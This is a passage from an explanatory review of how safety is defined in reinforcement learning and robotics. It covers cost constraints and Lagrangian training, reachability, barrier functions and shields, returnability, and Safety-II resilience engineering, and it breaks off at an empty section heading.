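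One response is to limit variance. The version in the survey constrains the variance of the total reward and is used mainly in finance. However, an unusually good run raises the variance as much as an unusually bad one, and a policy that does equally badly every time has a variance of zero.

Another response is to limit the average of the worst runs, or conditional value at risk (CVaR). For the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs, it is

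$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\, du$$

where $C$ is the total cost of a run and $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of runs do not exceed. With 100 test runs and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is simply the average of the ten costliest runs, which is 100 in the example above. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if this average is within the limit. The measure ignores the cheaper 90% of runs, and it averages out differences among the worst ones. If one run costs 250 and the other 99 cost nothing, the ten costliest average 25, and the policy passes.

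In some uses, even a single violation is unacceptable. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) give the example of a Mars rover, where one mistake could end the mission. They require every step to stay within its limit, including during training. Their method estimates the cost of each action, adds a margin for error, and allows the action only if the total is within the limit. If no action is allowed, the robot makes an emergency stop and restarts from a safe state.

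This method ensures safety only with high probability, and only if the margin is correct and the stop always works. After a stop, the robot has to be carried back to its starting point, and a rover on Mars has nobody nearby to do that. The paper acknowledges that such stops can be expensive in hazardous places and leaves it to future work to have the robot learn its own way back.

### The Lagrangian method

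The limit on expected total cost became the most popular version largely because it is easy to train with. The Lagrangian method puts a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on each unit of cost and combines the two aims into one quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Training looks for the policy with the largest $\mathcal{L}$, evaluating each policy at the multiplier that makes its $\mathcal{L}$ smallest. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising the multiplier lowers $\mathcal{L}$ without bound, so that policy cannot be the best choice. If a policy is within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, and a multiplier of zero gives the smallest $\mathcal{L}$. Policies within the limit are therefore compared only on reward.

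In practice, training alternates between the policy and the price.

1. The program starts with some policy and some price, say $\lambda = 0.5$.
2. It runs the policy for a batch of episodes and records the rewards and costs.
3. An ordinary RL algorithm improves the policy, using $r_t - \lambda c_t$ as the reward.
4. The program compares the average cost $\hat{C}$ with the limit and adjusts the price, where $\eta$ is a small step size: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\big)$
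5. It goes back to step 2.

With a cost limit of 25 and a step size of $\eta = 0.01$, an average cost of 45 raises the Lagrange multiplier from 0.5 to 0.7. If the next batch has an average cost of 15, the multiplier falls to 0.6.

Step 3 explains much of the method's popularity. Subtracting the cost multiplied by $\lambda$ from the reward gives another reward, so existing algorithms still work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls $\lambda$ a "learned price of constraint violation" and notes that widely used algorithms such as PPO need relatively small changes to their code. The modified version of PPO, called PPO-Lagrangian, is a standard baseline. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), Lagrangian methods dominate safe RL among approaches that learn without a model of their environment.

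### What the Lagrangian method guarantees

The Lagrangian method guarantees very little during training. The multiplier, which sets how heavily cost is penalised, rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit, so the method relies on violations to find the right penalty. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compare the multiplier's update to an integral controller, which reacts to the sum of past errors. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, and it is still high when the cost drops below. The policy then becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls, and the cost overshoots again. Stooke and colleagues damp these swings by adding terms that respond to the current excess and to how fast it is changing.

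Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, still find oscillation and frequent violations in both the classical method and the damped one. Their own controller cuts violations by up to 74%, so some remain even in the best case. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state, and notes that a network that learns these multipliers can set them too high for safe states near hazards.

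Many mathematical guarantees apply to the average cost of all the policies produced during training. *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) defines constraint violation this way. If the limit is 25 and training alternates between policies with costs of 45 and 5, the average meets the limit, but every other policy breaks it. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces the weakness of the earlier guarantees to this kind of cancellation, in which oscillation lets costs below the limit offset costs above it.

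Engineers deploy a single policy, usually the last one from training. In an experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), a standard method oscillated and ended on a policy that broke its constraint, while two modified methods settled on policies that met it. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that the last policy converges for any number of constraints, assuming the algorithm can compute each policy's value exactly. Exact values are not available for a large neural network in a complicated environment. Tetteh and Fleming point out that, with neural networks, the method does not guarantee even that average cost stays within its limit. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists no theoretical safety guarantee for PPO-Lagrangian during or after training.

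Some other algorithms offer guarantees during learning. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every policy the algorithm runs while learning meets the limit with high probability, but the limit is on expected cost, so single runs can exceed it. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves zero violation only after an initial estimation phase, in which policies may be unsafe. That phase would still be a danger on a physical machine.

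### How often trained policies break their limits

Much of the early evidence came from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots and hazards that OpenAI released in 2019. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results on it in 2020, but those scores are now mainly of historical interest.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *CRAX*. They built eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty (24 settings) and trained each method ten times per setting for 500 million steps. A method counts as safe in a setting if its final policies have an average cost below 25 over 128 test episodes. The table includes six of the eight methods they tested.

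| Method | Settings within the limit (of 24) | Settings with the highest reward among safe methods |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS (restricts each policy update) | 20 | 6 |
| P3O (raises a penalty while the limit is broken) | 17 | 8 |
| PPO with costs subtracted from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| Sauté | 6 | 1 |
| PPO with no constraint | 3 | 2 |

PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit most reliably but seldom achieved the highest reward. Sauté is designed to keep every run within the limit, but often even its average cost exceeded it, so a strict constraint in the problem statement does not mean that the trained policy will satisfy it. At the lowest difficulty, PPO with no constraint also ended within the limit on two tasks, so the passes counted there show little about how well a method controls cost.

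Final scores also don't show what happens during training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods throughout training on the easiest version of a task in which a simulated humanoid must run below a speed limit. All four finished within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it earlier, and P3O's average overshoot was larger than the limit itself. Even measures of safety during training can be incomplete. The one in *CSPO* (2026) counts how often training breaks the limit, but leaves out the first 30% of training.

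Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. They set a cost limit of 25 and ran each trained policy for 100 test episodes. In every combination of algorithm and task they report, the 10% of episodes with the highest costs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of the algorithms also had average costs above the limit. On the simplest task, three of them averaged 47 to 52. CPO, another of the five, stayed within the limit on that task with an average of 19, but its worst episodes averaged 139, and it earned about a ninth of the reward that those three did.

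These results look worse than those in *CRAX*, partly because the test is stricter. But PPO-Lagrangian also failed the average-cost test here, with an average of 55. Shorter training may explain part of the gap, since Tetteh and Fleming trained for one million steps, against 500 million in *CRAX*. The tasks also differ. Most of Tetteh and Fleming's results rest on three training runs or fewer, so the exact multiples are uncertain, but even the smallest is far from borderline.

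Tetteh and Fleming then tried stronger constraints on the navigation tasks, including a version of Sauté's remaining budget and penalties that respond to the worst episodes. Reward collapsed towards zero before the worst episodes came within the limit. Results were better on running tasks with a speed limit, where one method was tail-safe in every training run on three of four tasks. They suggest that the worst episodes are controllable when a policy can often finish an episode with both high reward and low cost. A running robot can do this by slowing down a little, but a robot that has to cross a field of hazards may have no such option.

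How often a policy exceeds its limit is a separate question from how far it exceeds it. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods on a simulated four-legged robot. One exceeded its limit in 18.4% of episodes, by about 12 when it did, and the other in 35.6%, by about 6. Across all episodes, the average excess was about 2.2 for both, which would make the two look equally safe.

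### Humanoid and aerial robots

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, November 2026) applies this approach to two physical robots, a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. It aims to keep the probability of leaving the safe set during an episode below 10% for the humanoid and 5% for the drone. At each update, the method checks the change that PPO proposes against a condition meant to keep the next policy within the constraint. If the change fails, the method uses the closest change that passes, so it needs no penalty weight that could oscillate.

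They trained the policies in simulation, five times for each task, and measured the share of episodes with at least one violation. When squatting, the humanoid had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground. When crawling, it had to keep its base and head below 0.2 metres. On the squatting task, the new method broke the constraint less often than PPO-Lagrangian with very similar performance, and it had fewer violations and better performance than CPO. Plain PPO with a safety penalty did about as well if the penalty had the right weight, but that weight depended heavily on the task, and the researchers know of no way to choose it beforehand. On the drone, the new method kept violations low throughout training, while PPO with penalties traded safety for reward, and larger penalties made its training unstable.

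The policies then ran on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided obstacles that moved towards it. This shows that the behaviour can carry over from simulation, but not that the drone meets the 5% target. Showing that would take about 60 flights in a row without a violation, under the conditions in which the drone will be used, because $N$ runs without a failure support a failure rate of about $3/N$.

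The theory does not settle the matter either. A signal that reported only whether a whole episode was safe tended to stall learning, so Mestres and colleagues trained on a cost for each step and used Boole's inequality to get back to the chance of any violation. Without discounting, a policy that meets their cost limit also meets the target $\delta$. With a discount factor $\gamma$, they prove only that

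$$\Pr(\text{leaving the safe set}) \le \delta\,\kappa(\gamma), \qquad \kappa(\gamma) = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}$$

The humanoid's episodes last 500 steps and its discount factor is 0.99, which makes $\kappa$ about 30. For a target of 10%, the right-hand side is then about 3, and a probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound excludes nothing. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees are loose and that the experiments do not meet some of the theory's conditions, such as the required number of trial runs per update, which grows with the number of weights in the policy. The evidence that these policies are safe is therefore the violation rate measured in simulation.

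### Choosing the cost and the limit

The main attraction of this definition is that it connects what engineers want to what a computer can optimise and test. Once they have fixed the cost, the limit and the kind of condition, anyone can run the policy and check the result. A limit is also easier to interpret than a penalty weight. If each step above a speed limit costs one unit, a cost limit of 25 allows 25 such steps per run, whereas a penalty weight of 0.15 has no obvious meaning. Tomilin and colleagues argue that constraints are often an easier way for designers to express what they want than a reward. The squatting experiment supports this, since the penalty worked only after tuning.

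The objection is that the mathematics takes the cost and the limit as given, although these most need justification. Researchers often take them from earlier work. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) sets its limit to 25 "as recommended in the original paper". *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows earlier work in using 10 for one group of tasks and 5 for two others. The speed limits in *CRAX* are fractions of the speed that a robot reaches when nothing restrains it, so they reflect the difficulty of the task and not the speed at which somebody would get hurt. In another *CRAX* task, a robot pushes a block towards a goal and incurs a cost only if the robot itself touches a hazard, so pushing the block into the hazard would incur no cost even if the hazard were a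 person.

Defenders of the framework can reply that benchmarks exist to compare algorithms, so any reasonable limit will do. In a real application the limit would come from outside, just as society sets the tolerable level of risk. The framework can also help engineers choose a limit, because they can test how much reward they would lose under a stricter one before committing to it. When Tomilin and colleagues set the limit to 15, 25 and 35, PPO-Lagrangian adapted to each, and lowering it from 25 to 15 lost more reward than raising it from 25 to 35 gained.

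Even if the cost limit isn't arbitrary, someone still has to connect cost to harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a hazard analysis found a one-in-a-million chance of injury for each step above the speed limit. If each such step adds 1 to the cost, an expected cost of at most 25 per run would mean at most 25 expected injuries from speeding per million runs. Engineers could compare that figure with a tolerable risk. Without such an estimate, they can tell whether a policy meets its limit but not how dangerous it is.

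The connection can also break during training, because the algorithm searches for ways to gain reward that the cost function doesn't penalize. The delivery vehicle that learned to drive everywhere in reverse could stay below the speed limit and outside every damaging zone, and so incur zero cost.

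## Safety as staying in, or being able to return to, safe states

A cost signal registers harm when it happens, which may be too late to prevent it. In control engineering, the states that must never occur, such as a robot hitting a wall, form the failure set, and all other states form the safe set. But as Schoellig and colleagues point out, a system can satisfy its constraints now and still have no way to avoid violating them later. Control engineers therefore call a state safe only if some sequence of actions from that state keeps the system out of the failure set for ever.

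Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². It needs $v^2/2a = 2$ metres to stop. If it reacts half a second late, it travels another metre first, so it needs 3 metres.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | With a half-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.5 m | 1 m |
| 2 m/s | 2 m | 3 m |
| 3 m/s | 4.5 m | 6 m |

When the robot is 1.5 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s, it has hit nothing, so a cost that counts collisions is still zero. But the robot can no longer avoid a collision. Even if it brakes fully without delay, it will hit the wall at 1 m/s.

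### The largest controlled invariant set

A set of states is controlled invariant if, from every state in the set, at least one available action leads to another state in the set. A controller that keeps choosing such actions can stay there for ever. Merging two controlled invariant sets gives another one, because each state keeps the action that worked before. There is therefore a largest controlled invariant set that avoids the failure set $U$:

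$$S^{*} = \{\, s_0 : \text{some policy keeps } s_t \notin U \text{ for every } t \ge 0 \,\}$$

For the robot, $S^{*}$ contains every combination of distance $x$ and speed $v$ with $x \ge v^2/2$, or $x \ge v^2/2 + v/2$ with the delay. $S^{*}$ is smaller than the safe set because the robot has momentum and limited braking force. If the robot could stop instantly, the two sets would be the same.

Real systems also face disturbances, such as wind, slopes and errors in the model. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes a state only if a single policy can avoid failure under every disturbance within a stated bound. If a slippery floor can reduce the robot's braking to 0.8 m/s², it needs 2.5 metres to stop from 2 m/s, so at that speed the states between 2 and 2.5 metres are no longer in $S^{*}$. A wider bound therefore protects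 against more conditions but leaves the robot fewer states to work in.

It is hard to prove that a neural network policy will always keep the system inside $S^{*}$. Engineers can instead leave the learned policy unchanged and put a safety filter between it and the motors. The filter passes on actions it can certify as safe and changes the rest. The safety argument then depends on the filter, which has a specification even though the policy does not. There are three main ways to build such a filter.

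### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis works backwards from the failure set.

1. The engineer divides the range of each state variable into small intervals, which gives a grid of states, and marks the states in the failure set.
2. A program looks for unmarked states where every action could lead to a marked state under some allowed disturbance. It marks these too.
3. The program repeats step 2 until it finds no more such states. The states still unmarked form $S^{*}$, to the precision of the grid.
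4. In use, the filter lets the policy act as long as its action leads to an unmarked state under every allowed disturbance. Otherwise, the filter switches to an action that does.

Programs usually store a number for each state instead of a mark. Let $g(s)$ be the margin in state $s$, such as the distance to the wall, with negative values in the failure set. Oh and colleagues use the equation

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ g(s),\; \max_{a} \min_{w} V\big(f(s,a,w)\big) \Big\}$$

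where $f(s,a,w)$ is the next state after action $a$ and disturbance $w$. $V(s)$ is the smallest margin that the controller can still guarantee from then on, and $S^{*}$ consists of the states where it is zero or more. With no disturbance or delay, the robot has $V = 3$ metres when it is 5 metres from the wall at 2 m/s, because it can stop with 3 metres to spare.

The main drawback is the size of the grid. With 100 values per variable, the robot's distance and speed give 10,000 states. Oh and colleagues use a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, which would give $10^{72}$ states, so they learn $V$ by reinforcement learning instead. One network chooses actions to keep the margin large, another chooses disturbances to shrink it, and a third estimates $V$. They also tested the method on a pendulum with two variables, and the learned set nearly matched the exact set computed on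 a grid.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function lets engineers certify a set of states without computing the whole of $S^{*}$. It is a function $b(s)$ that is negative throughout the failure set and zero or more on the states to be certified. From each certified state, some action must satisfy

$$b(s_{t+1}) - b(s_t) \;\ge\; -\alpha\big(b(s_t)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$ and $\alpha(r) \le r$. The value of $b$ may fall, but never by more than its current size, so it cannot go from positive to negative. The filter applies this condition at every step.

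1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts the next state with a model and computes $b$ there.
3. If the condition holds, the filter passes the action on.
4. If it doesn't, the filter finds the action closest to the proposed one for which it does.

For the robot without a delay, let the time step be 0.1 seconds, $b = x - v^2/2$ and $\alpha(r) = 0.1r$, so that $b$ may lose at most a tenth of its value per step. Continuing at 2 m/s lowers $b$ by 0.2 per step, which is allowed until the robot is 4 metres from the wall. At 3 metres, $b$ is 1 and may fall only to 0.9, but continuing at 2 m/s would lower it to 0.8. Braking at about 0.5 m/s², half the maximum, satisfies the condition.

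A filter that switches only at the last moment would not intervene until the robot was 2 metres from the wall, and would then brake fully. This leaves no room for error in its estimate of $V$. Oh and colleagues compared both kinds of filter on their simulated quadruped while an opponent pushed its body with up to 50 newtons. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 16% with no filter, 38% with the switching filter and 100% with the barrier filter. They attribute the switching filter's poor result to its late interventions, which amplified the errors in the learned values. The switching filter also switched back and forth so often that the robot made little progress.

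Schoellig and colleagues note that a barrier function $b$ is hard to construct for nonlinear systems and generally certifies only part of $S^{*}$, so the filter may forbid safe actions. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues group barrier functions with the strictest kind of cost constraint, which must hold at every step with probability one.

### Shields

A shield overrides the policy whenever the policy's action would be unsafe. One common design uses a backup policy, which for the robot could be full braking.

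1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The shield predicts the state that would follow.
3. From that state, it simulates the backup policy until the robot has stopped or reached some other state where it can remain safely.
4. If the simulated run avoids the failure set, the shield allows the proposed action. Otherwise it applies the backup policy immediately.

If the robot starts in a state from which the backup policy works, it can always switch to that policy, because the shield allows an action only after checking in simulation that the backup policy would work from the resulting state. This holds only if the simulation is accurate.

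A predictive safety filter is similar, but it plans a new escape route at each step instead of simulating a fixed one. It can therefore approve more actions, but it has to solve an optimisation problem while the robot is moving. *Shield-Loco* (2026) uses such a filter to stop a four-legged robot from stepping on objects such as phones and cables. The learned walking policy is frozen and keeps running 50 times per second however long the planner takes, so slow planning makes the plan out of date but doesn't upset the robot's balance.

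When observations are delayed, a shield has to estimate the current state from old ones. It should then allow an action only if the action is safe in every state the system could have reached since then. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to delayed observations and tests them in a driving simulator.

Shields can reduce accidents without preventing them all. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a shield reduced the collision rate of a learned robot policy from 65.62% to 27.27% of episodes, while task success fell only slightly, from 62.93% to 61.38%. Because collisions still occurred in more than a quarter of episodes, the shield fell far short of keeping the system out of the failure set permanently.

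The definition also gives no way to choose between actions once the system has left $S^{*}$. When the robot is 1.5 metres from the wall at 2 m/s, braking and driving on both end in the failure set, although braking does less damage because the robot hits the wall at 1 m/s instead of 2 m/s. *FAITH* (2026) handles such cases by choosing actions that bring the predicted peak harm close to its minimum. This adds a measure of severity, which the risk definition already includes.

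### Being able to return

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists one definition under which agents are safe if "they never reach unsafe states" and another that allows "reversible errors". The second comes from *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012), which defines safety as being able to return to an earlier state.

Moldovan and Abbeel start from ergodicity. An environment is ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other, so every mistake can eventually be undone. Standard RL theory assumes this because its exploration methods learn by favouring rarely visited states. Such a method is guaranteed to find a good policy only if no early choice cuts it off from the states it still has to try. Moldovan and Abbeel observe that researchers present the assumption as a harmless technicality, although it fails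 for most physical systems. For example, a helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot take off again.

They replace the assumption with a constraint on the policy. A policy is safe at level $q$ if, when someone recalls the system at time $T$, a return policy $\pi_r$ can bring it home with at least that probability:

$$\Pr\big(\pi_r \text{ reaches home from } s_T\big) \ge q$$

The probability covers chance events, the moment of recall and uncertainty about the environment. The return policy must be the same for every environment the designers consider possible. If the way back is on the left in one possible environment and on the right in another, a route home exists in both, but the robot lacks the information to choose the right one.

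Averaging the possible environments doesn't work either. Suppose a slope is equally likely to be climbable or not. An averaged model treats each attempt as a new coin toss, so a robot that tries ten times appears to have a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. But the slope is the same on every attempt, so the robot's actual chance is 50% however often it tries.

Moldovan and Abbeel also argue that safety is a property of policies, not states. If crossing a ledge carries a 1% chance of a fatal fall, a robot that crosses once has a 99% chance of surviving, but one that crosses a hundred times has only about a 37% chance. Whether the ledge meets a given safety level therefore depends on how often the policy crosses it. A control engineer who plans for the worst case would avoid this problem by excluding the ledge altogether, but then the robot would never reach the other side.

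Deciding whether a policy of the required kind exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Moldovan and Abbeel's method therefore uses the averaged model and adds a penalty where the environment is uncertain. This gives a lower bound on the chance of return, so its policies meet the required level but may be overcautious. In one small example, the method overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two.

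The test used a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, based on real terrain data. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. The table shows how much each explorer reduced the uncertainty in its height map over 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
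|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

Relaxing the requirement from 98% to 70% improved exploration a great deal, but the explorer with no requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. These figures come from a single area, though the safety constraint also increased the share explored in randomly generated grid worlds.

### Between the two kinds of assurance

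Returnability is usually a weaker requirement than staying in $S^{*}$, because it allows mistakes that the system can undo. It can also be stricter. A rover sitting undamaged at the bottom of the crater may never enter the failure set and so satisfy the control engineer's definition forever, but it fails Moldovan and Abbeel's definition because it cannot get home.

Returnability falls between failure-centred and resilience-centred assurance. Like resilience, it permits deviation and requires recovery. However, designers choose the home state in advance and must describe the possible environments, so it covers recovery only from situations they have allowed for. It also requires failure-centred evidence, namely a bound on the probability of not returning. Whether trained agents recover well in practice is a separate question that requires experiments.

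Returnability alone also ignores harm done on the way. A helicopter that injures a bystander would still meet the requirement if it could then land at its base. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework lets designers add other constraints, such as a limit on the chance of leaving a chosen set of states, or a deadline for getting home. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires the agent to be able to return and to travel only through safe states, both on the way out and on the way back. Its algorithm finds return routes by starting with the states the agent must be able to return to, adding the safe states from which one action leads there, and repeating this to find longer routes.

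Returning to a safe state may also be of little use if the system cannot stay there. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) therefore requires a controller to reach a target without failing and then remain in it safely. In simulated car racing, the target was to be ahead of an opponent. Across 1,000 races per filter, a filter that only avoided failure kept 98.2% of races safe but averaged one successful overtake per race. A filter that aimed for the target without having to stay there kept only 56.8% of races safe and averaged 3.59 overtakes. The filter that required both kept 98.0% of races safe and averaged 9.63 overtakes.

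### Counting disturbances

Another way to measure resilience is to count the disturbances a policy can withstand. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy's breaking point as the smallest number of disturbances that makes it miss its target, such as a required minimum probability of avoiding the failure set. A disturbance replaces the policy's chosen action with another, as when the policy directs a drone up but wind blows it to the right.

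If a gust moves a drone by one grid square, a drone flying right beside a row of trees has a breaking point of one gust. With one empty square between the drone and the trees, the breaking point is two. Grover and colleagues argue that ordinary probabilistic models obscure this difference by averaging over gusts, while a model in which the worst possible gust can occur at any time may rule out efficient routes unnecessarily.

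The number of disturbances needed to break a policy can be given as a worst case or an average. In one of Grover and colleagues' examples, the worst case is two but the average is only 1.1, because the second disturbance occurs in only one run in ten. Sometimes no finite number is enough. If each gust pushes a drone back one square from its target, a finite number of gusts only delays it, but a gust at every second step stops it from ever arriving. In such cases, Grover and colleagues measure the breaking point as a frequency, here one half.

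This measure comes closer to resilience than a set of permitted states does, because it describes how much disturbance a policy can withstand. But it doesn't always reflect the value of recovery. A drone that steers back to its path after each gust can survive any number of gusts if they are far enough apart, while one that stays where the wind left it will hit the trees at the second gust, however long after the first it comes. Both have a worst-case breaking point of two, because the count assumes the worst possible timing. The work is also theoretical, and its algorithms need a model of the system and a list of the possible disturbances.

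### When the model is wrong

The main objection to all these guarantees is that they hold only for the assumed model and disturbances. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this, treating the disturbance bound as part of the system's operating conditions. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 4 metres to stop from 2 m/s. A filter that assumes 1 m/s² could let it get as close as 2 metres from the wall at that speed, and the robot would crash even though the proof was correct.

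Tests on physical robots show that this is a practical problem. *Layered Safety* (2026) compared a slow filter that plans ahead, a fast one that accounts only for the next moment, and a combination of the two. One of the filters, used alone, failed to avoid moving obstacles in all ten trials. The planning filter failed because it updated too slowly, and the fast filter failed partly because of a model that ignored the limits of the robot's motors. The combination worked best, including when someone rolled a yoga ball towards a humanoid robot at 1.1 m/s.

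Engineers can respond by assuming larger disturbances, but this makes the robot more cautious all the time. If it assumed braking of 0.5 m/s², it would have to keep twice the stopping distance even on dry floors. Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, attribute some of this caution to the usual form of the bound, which limits each disturbance separately and so allows full-strength disturbances to continue forever. They instead limit the total effort of all disturbances, so a single push can be large if such pushes are rare. Their filter estimates the least effort that would cause a failure, which is a continuous counterpart of counting disturbances. A robot walking past a nearby box may then count as quite safe, because steering it into the box would take a lot of effort.

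In a simulated crowd, the usual bounds gave too little protection when they were small and kept the robot from making progress when they were large. The effort budget balanced safety and progress better than any bound So and colleagues tried. It also gave the highest safety rate among the filters they tested on a real four-legged robot. That robot had to avoid a drone that kept turning towards it, although the drones in training had flown straight. This result is good evidence that a better description of disturbances can help outside the simulator. Somebody still has to choose the budget, though, and the proof doesn't cover disturbances that exceed it.

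Learning the filter from data avoids the need for an explicit model, but it weakens the guarantee. So and colleagues prove their results for the exact effort value and acknowledge that these results do not automatically extend to the learned estimate. *Winning a Won Game* and *FAITH* acknowledge similar gaps. Statistical tests of a learned filter can provide a probabilistic guarantee, but this is a claim about the risk of failure, not a guarantee that the system will never fail.

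A hardware test from October 2026 shows the gap between a safety proof and performance on a real robot. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested a learned barrier filter on a delivery robot that drives at constant forward speed, so it must steer to avoid obstacles. The filter had been trained only on synthetic warehouse data. The robot completed all ten randomised obstacle layouts with the filter, seven with the best planner that had no filter, and at most four with planners based on geometry alone. The filter's advantage over the geometric planners is unlikely to be due to chance, but its advantage over the best unfiltered planner could be. Ten successes in a row are also compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four.

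During these runs, the barrier value sometimes fell slightly below zero, possibly because of sensor noise or model errors. The robot was then outside the filter's certified set, so the guarantee no longer applied. It still avoided collisions because the engineers had added a margin around the obstacles and the filter was correcting its course.

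## Safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions

In the October 2026 test, the delivery robot sometimes left the states its filter could certify, but it never hit anything. An engineer who defines safety by permitted states would investigate why it left them. Resilience engineering researchers would be at least as interested in why the runs still went well.

Resilience engineering studies how people and organisations cope with events that nobody prepared them for. Fourteen researchers attended its first symposium, in Sweden in 2004. Erik Hollnagel, one of the field's leading figures, later argued for a new definition of safety in two white papers with different co-authors, both titled *From Safety-I to Safety-II*. The first (EUROCONTROL, 2013) is about managing air traffic in Europe, and the second (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) applies the same reasoning to hospitals.

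Safety-I is a state in which as few things as possible go wrong. Safety-II is a system's ability to function as required under varying conditions, so that as many everyday outcomes as possible are both intended and acceptable. Hollnagel and colleagues contrast the two as follows:

| | Safety-I | Safety-II |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Respond to accidents and to unacceptable risks | Keep trying to anticipate events |
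| People | Mostly a liability | A resource that makes the system flexible |
| Investigating an accident | Find the failures that caused it | Find out how the work usually succeeds, then why it didn't |
| Assessing risk | Identify causes and contributing factors | Find the conditions in which variation gets hard to control |

### Why change the definition

Safety-I assumes that engineers can understand a system by breaking it down into its parts. Hollnagel and colleagues accept that this often works for equipment but argue that it doesn't work for an emergency department, where a change in one part affects others and the work changes before anyone can finish describing it.

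Safety-I also assumes that each part of a system either works or fails, which is called bimodality. Critics of Safety-I accept this for equipment but not for people. A doctor who read a guideline of fifty or more pages for every patient with asthma would have almost no time left to treat anyone, so doctors adapt what they do to the patient and the time available. These adjustments are usually why the work succeeds, but occasionally several of them combine and cause harm. Managers who tried to eliminate this variation would therefore prevent successes as well as failures.

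The remaining reason is that studying only failures leaves out most of the evidence. If something fails once in 10,000 times, investigators study the one failure in depth and ignore the 9,999 successes. That rate is only an illustration. EUROCONTROL gives the chance of being in a fatal accident on a commercial flight as 1.4 in ten million, while Hollnagel and colleagues put the failure rate for hospital patients at between a few per cent and 10%. They add that a perfect record leaves Safety-I with nothing to measure, so managers cannot show that their spending on safety achieved anything.

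Successes can provide information about safety that a failure count does not. Suppose a delivery robot stops for pedestrians 10,000 times in a year, usually with half a metre to spare, and hits one person. The next year it makes the same number of stops and again hits one person, but it usually stops with only five centimetres to spare. Its failure rate is the same, but the robot has become more dangerous.

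The two white papers differ on where the argument applies. EUROCONTROL treats air traffic management as a system that nobody can usefully break down into parts. Hollnagel and colleagues group aviation with mining and manufacturing, which they describe as well engineered and needing only small adjustments from people. An engineer deciding whether the argument covers a learned controller therefore has to look at the reasons behind it rather than the list of industries.

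### Four abilities

*From protection to resilience* (Hollnagel, 2008) defines a resilient system as one that can adjust how it works before, during or after a disturbance, and so keep going even after a major mishap. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* uses almost the same working definition, except that the system must go on performing "as required". The definition does not specify who sets the requirement.

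Hollnagel divides resilience into four abilities. The examples here are about imagined staff who run a heating network like the one at the ETA Research Factory.

- Responding means fitting a prepared response to the situation. If the boiler fails while a cogeneration unit is out for repair, the staff cannot simply follow the manual.
- Monitoring means watching both the surroundings and the system's own performance, and reconsidering from time to time what to watch. The staff might start checking a pump that nobody used to worry about.
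- Anticipating means looking beyond the near future, for example to a gas shortage next winter.
- Learning means choosing which experiences to learn from and turning them into changes in procedures, roles or the organisation itself.

### Extending capacity at a boundary

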